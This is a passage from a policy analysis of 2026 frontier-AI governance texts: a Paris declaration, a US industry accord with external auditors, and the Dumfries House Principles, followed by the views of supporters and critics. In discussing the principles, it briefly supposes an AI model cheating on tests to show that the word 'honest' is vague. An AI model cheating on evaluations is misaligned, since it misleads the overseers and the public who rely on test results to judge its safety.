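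The declaration is stronger on disclosure. All signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. If they do this, the findings should be easier to compare than the Hiroshima reports. However, the signatories set no date for the repository and did not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

They also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This avoids the accord's main weakness, which is that companies set their own standards. But the commitment has no effect where no authority has established or recognised a standard. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the United States, whose government did not sign and whose task force did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting.

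The language on incidents is very cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify and report serious incidents, and of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". A signatory that did nothing about either would not be breaking its word. The governments were firmer about whistleblowers and committed to offering confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. An employee in one of the nine countries could check whether such a channel exists. These channels matter because insiders have supplied some of the most important evidence about AI companies so far.

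Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both texts. Under the accord, each must have an auditor or evaluator check its controls but need not publish the findings. Under the declaration, each must disclose the known risks of its models, and a company could hardly claim not to know about a serious risk that its auditor had reported. A critic could therefore reasonably cite the two texts together to ask for at least a summary of the findings. The other four signatories of the accord have not promised in Paris to disclose known risks.

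### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December several developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles had hosted in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted them. LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories, so Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all three documents.

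Under the ten principles, developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control, protect the environment, and respect prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

It's hard to see how a reviewer could score a company on the principles. A model that cheats in one test out of a hundred is more honest than one that cheats in half, but the word "honest" doesn't specify how much cheating would break the promise. The principles may do some good in other ways. The King described "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the drafting, and a shared statement of aims could make it easier to agree on something more specific. But the accord at least requires a company to hire somebody, and the principles add almost nothing to it for judging whether companies keep their promises.

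### Supporters and critics

The administration presents the accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

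Some signatories claimed less for the accord than the administration did. Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg as calling it "a start" and not "the only thing we will ever do", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it a start. This is a fair description of a page of commitments without dates. But a law may not follow. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and in September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" Congress's earlier proposals. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a law more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

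Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. He has a point, since few people are qualified to audit them. But if outsiders can't understand a model, the external auditor that he and the companies had just agreed on will achieve little. Complexity is also a poor reason to rely on the companies alone, because they know the most about their models and have the most to lose from a bad finding.

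Critics want the government to be able to penalise companies. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argues that companies make unsafe decisions because the public bears the consequences. An auditor alone doesn't change that. A company that learns of a flaw from its auditor still has to choose between fixing it and releasing its model before a rival does, and the accord penalises neither choice.

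Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, asked Congress in December for a standalone AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures. Microsoft's own paper proposes a system in which companies test their models, qualified outsiders assess them, and governments test for the most serious risks, with more scrutiny as the risk increases. The accord's signatories have made promises similar to the first two parts, but government testing would also give the public a tester that the company did not choose and could not dismiss.

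Liability could make companies more careful about what they claim as well as what they do. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its planned share sale warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has good reason to be frank in a prospectus, since investors can sue if it misleads them. Someone harmed by a company that ignored the accord could not sue under the accord and would have to rely on other laws, as the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.
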